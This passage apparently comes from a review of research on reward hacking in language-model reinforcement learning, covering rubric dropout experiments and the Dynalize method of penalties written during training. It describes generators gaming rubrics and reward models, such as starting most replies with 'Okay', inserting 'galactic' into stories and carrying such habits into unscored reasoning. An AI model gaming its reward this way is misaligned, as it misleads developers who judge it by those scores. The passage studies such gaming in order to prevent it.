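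If this explanation is right, dropout should delay gaming without preventing it, and the results are consistent with that. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on science rubrics and measured true quality with a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much. With the full rubric, quality peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 points at step 600. With about half of the criteria dropped at each step, it reached a similar peak of 69.8 and fell by 16.4 points. On medical questions, average quality late in training was 28.2 with the full rubric and 30.1 with dropout.

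Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward good organisation, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and keeping or dropping each group as a whole. Putting more weight on the criteria that best distinguished a generator's answers from one another did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the generator was learning to game those criteria.

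Other work focuses on the judge or the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge, which let them identify when a generator began to exploit those biases. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins and presents this as an addition to methods such as dropout.

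### Penalties written during training

A reward model can learn preferences that nobody has put into words, which a rubric would miss. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model and used written criteria only for its faults, which they discovered as training went on. They call the method Dynalize.

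1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the generator's latest texts, labelled to show which ones training is reinforcing.
2. It looks for bad habits among the reinforced texts and can add one new penalty to a list, worded so that a judge can check it on a single text.
3. A smaller language model checks every new text against the whole list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the texts in a step trigger it.

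The reward becomes

r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that the text triggers).

A habit that raises the reward model's score by 0.3 points now lowers the total reward, while one that raises the score by 0.8 points still increases the total, but by much less than before.

The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks for 200 steps each. In the counselling task, the generator wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the creative writing task, the generator wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from readers' preferences. The researchers estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval (scored from 1 to 6) for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (scored from 0 to 100) for stories.

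| | Counselling: best score | Counselling: final score | Writing: best score | Writing: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, both benchmark scores rose to a peak and then fell while the reward kept rising. With penalties, the peaks were higher and the later declines were much smaller. The reward model's scores were lower with penalties, so a developer who compared the runs by those scores would have chosen the worse generator in both tasks.

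Among the unpenalised generators, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The habits also appeared in the generator's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning that named the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

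Over the counselling run, 20 penalties were added to the list, and several were soon removed. They covered habits such as asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, offering a menu of options, and explaining the science behind an exercise when nobody had asked. Without penalties in training, more than 90% of the generator's replies triggered at least one of them, and the average reply triggered more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

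The language model that writes the penalties reads many texts together, so it can detect repetitive habits that a reward model scoring texts one at a time can't. But each penalty applies to single texts, so a rule against conversational openings also discourages the occasional "Okay" that would have sounded natural.

The method can act only on habits that have already spread. Each sample contains two texts for each of 16 prompts, and a proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two of those prompts. A habit that appears in 1% of texts meets that condition in about 4% of samples, and one that appears in 5% of texts meets it in about 47%. Openings with "Okay" spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until the list included a penalty for them.

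Language models also judged both benchmarks, and no clinician or reader rated the results. In the main results, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling conversations, so the improvement could partly reflect its own biases. Two other language models graded the same conversations and also favoured the generator trained with penalties, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. A bias specific to GLM 5.2 is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all three models could share a bias that explains the improvement.

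Baldo and colleagues then tried two more familiar repairs on the counselling task. First they had the generator converse with a simulated patient for up to four replies and rewarded the average score. A reward model that sees earlier replies might detect that they all begin the same way. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward climbed, and some of the same patterns appeared, including the stacked questions.

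They also retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found. They built about 15,000 new pairs from answers in the training run and added them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. The reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after. When they trained a new generator against the retrained model, it also gamed the reward, mostly through different habits.

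This is good evidence that removing a list of known faults leaves others that training can exploit. It is weaker evidence against fresh annotation, because no person judged the new pairs. The penalty judge decided which answers were bad, and the preferred answers also had to be in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores. So the new data taught the retrained model to reject the listed habits but otherwise keep favouring what the old model had favoured, including any unlisted faults. Psychologists comparing the same answers might have objected to some of those unlisted faults.
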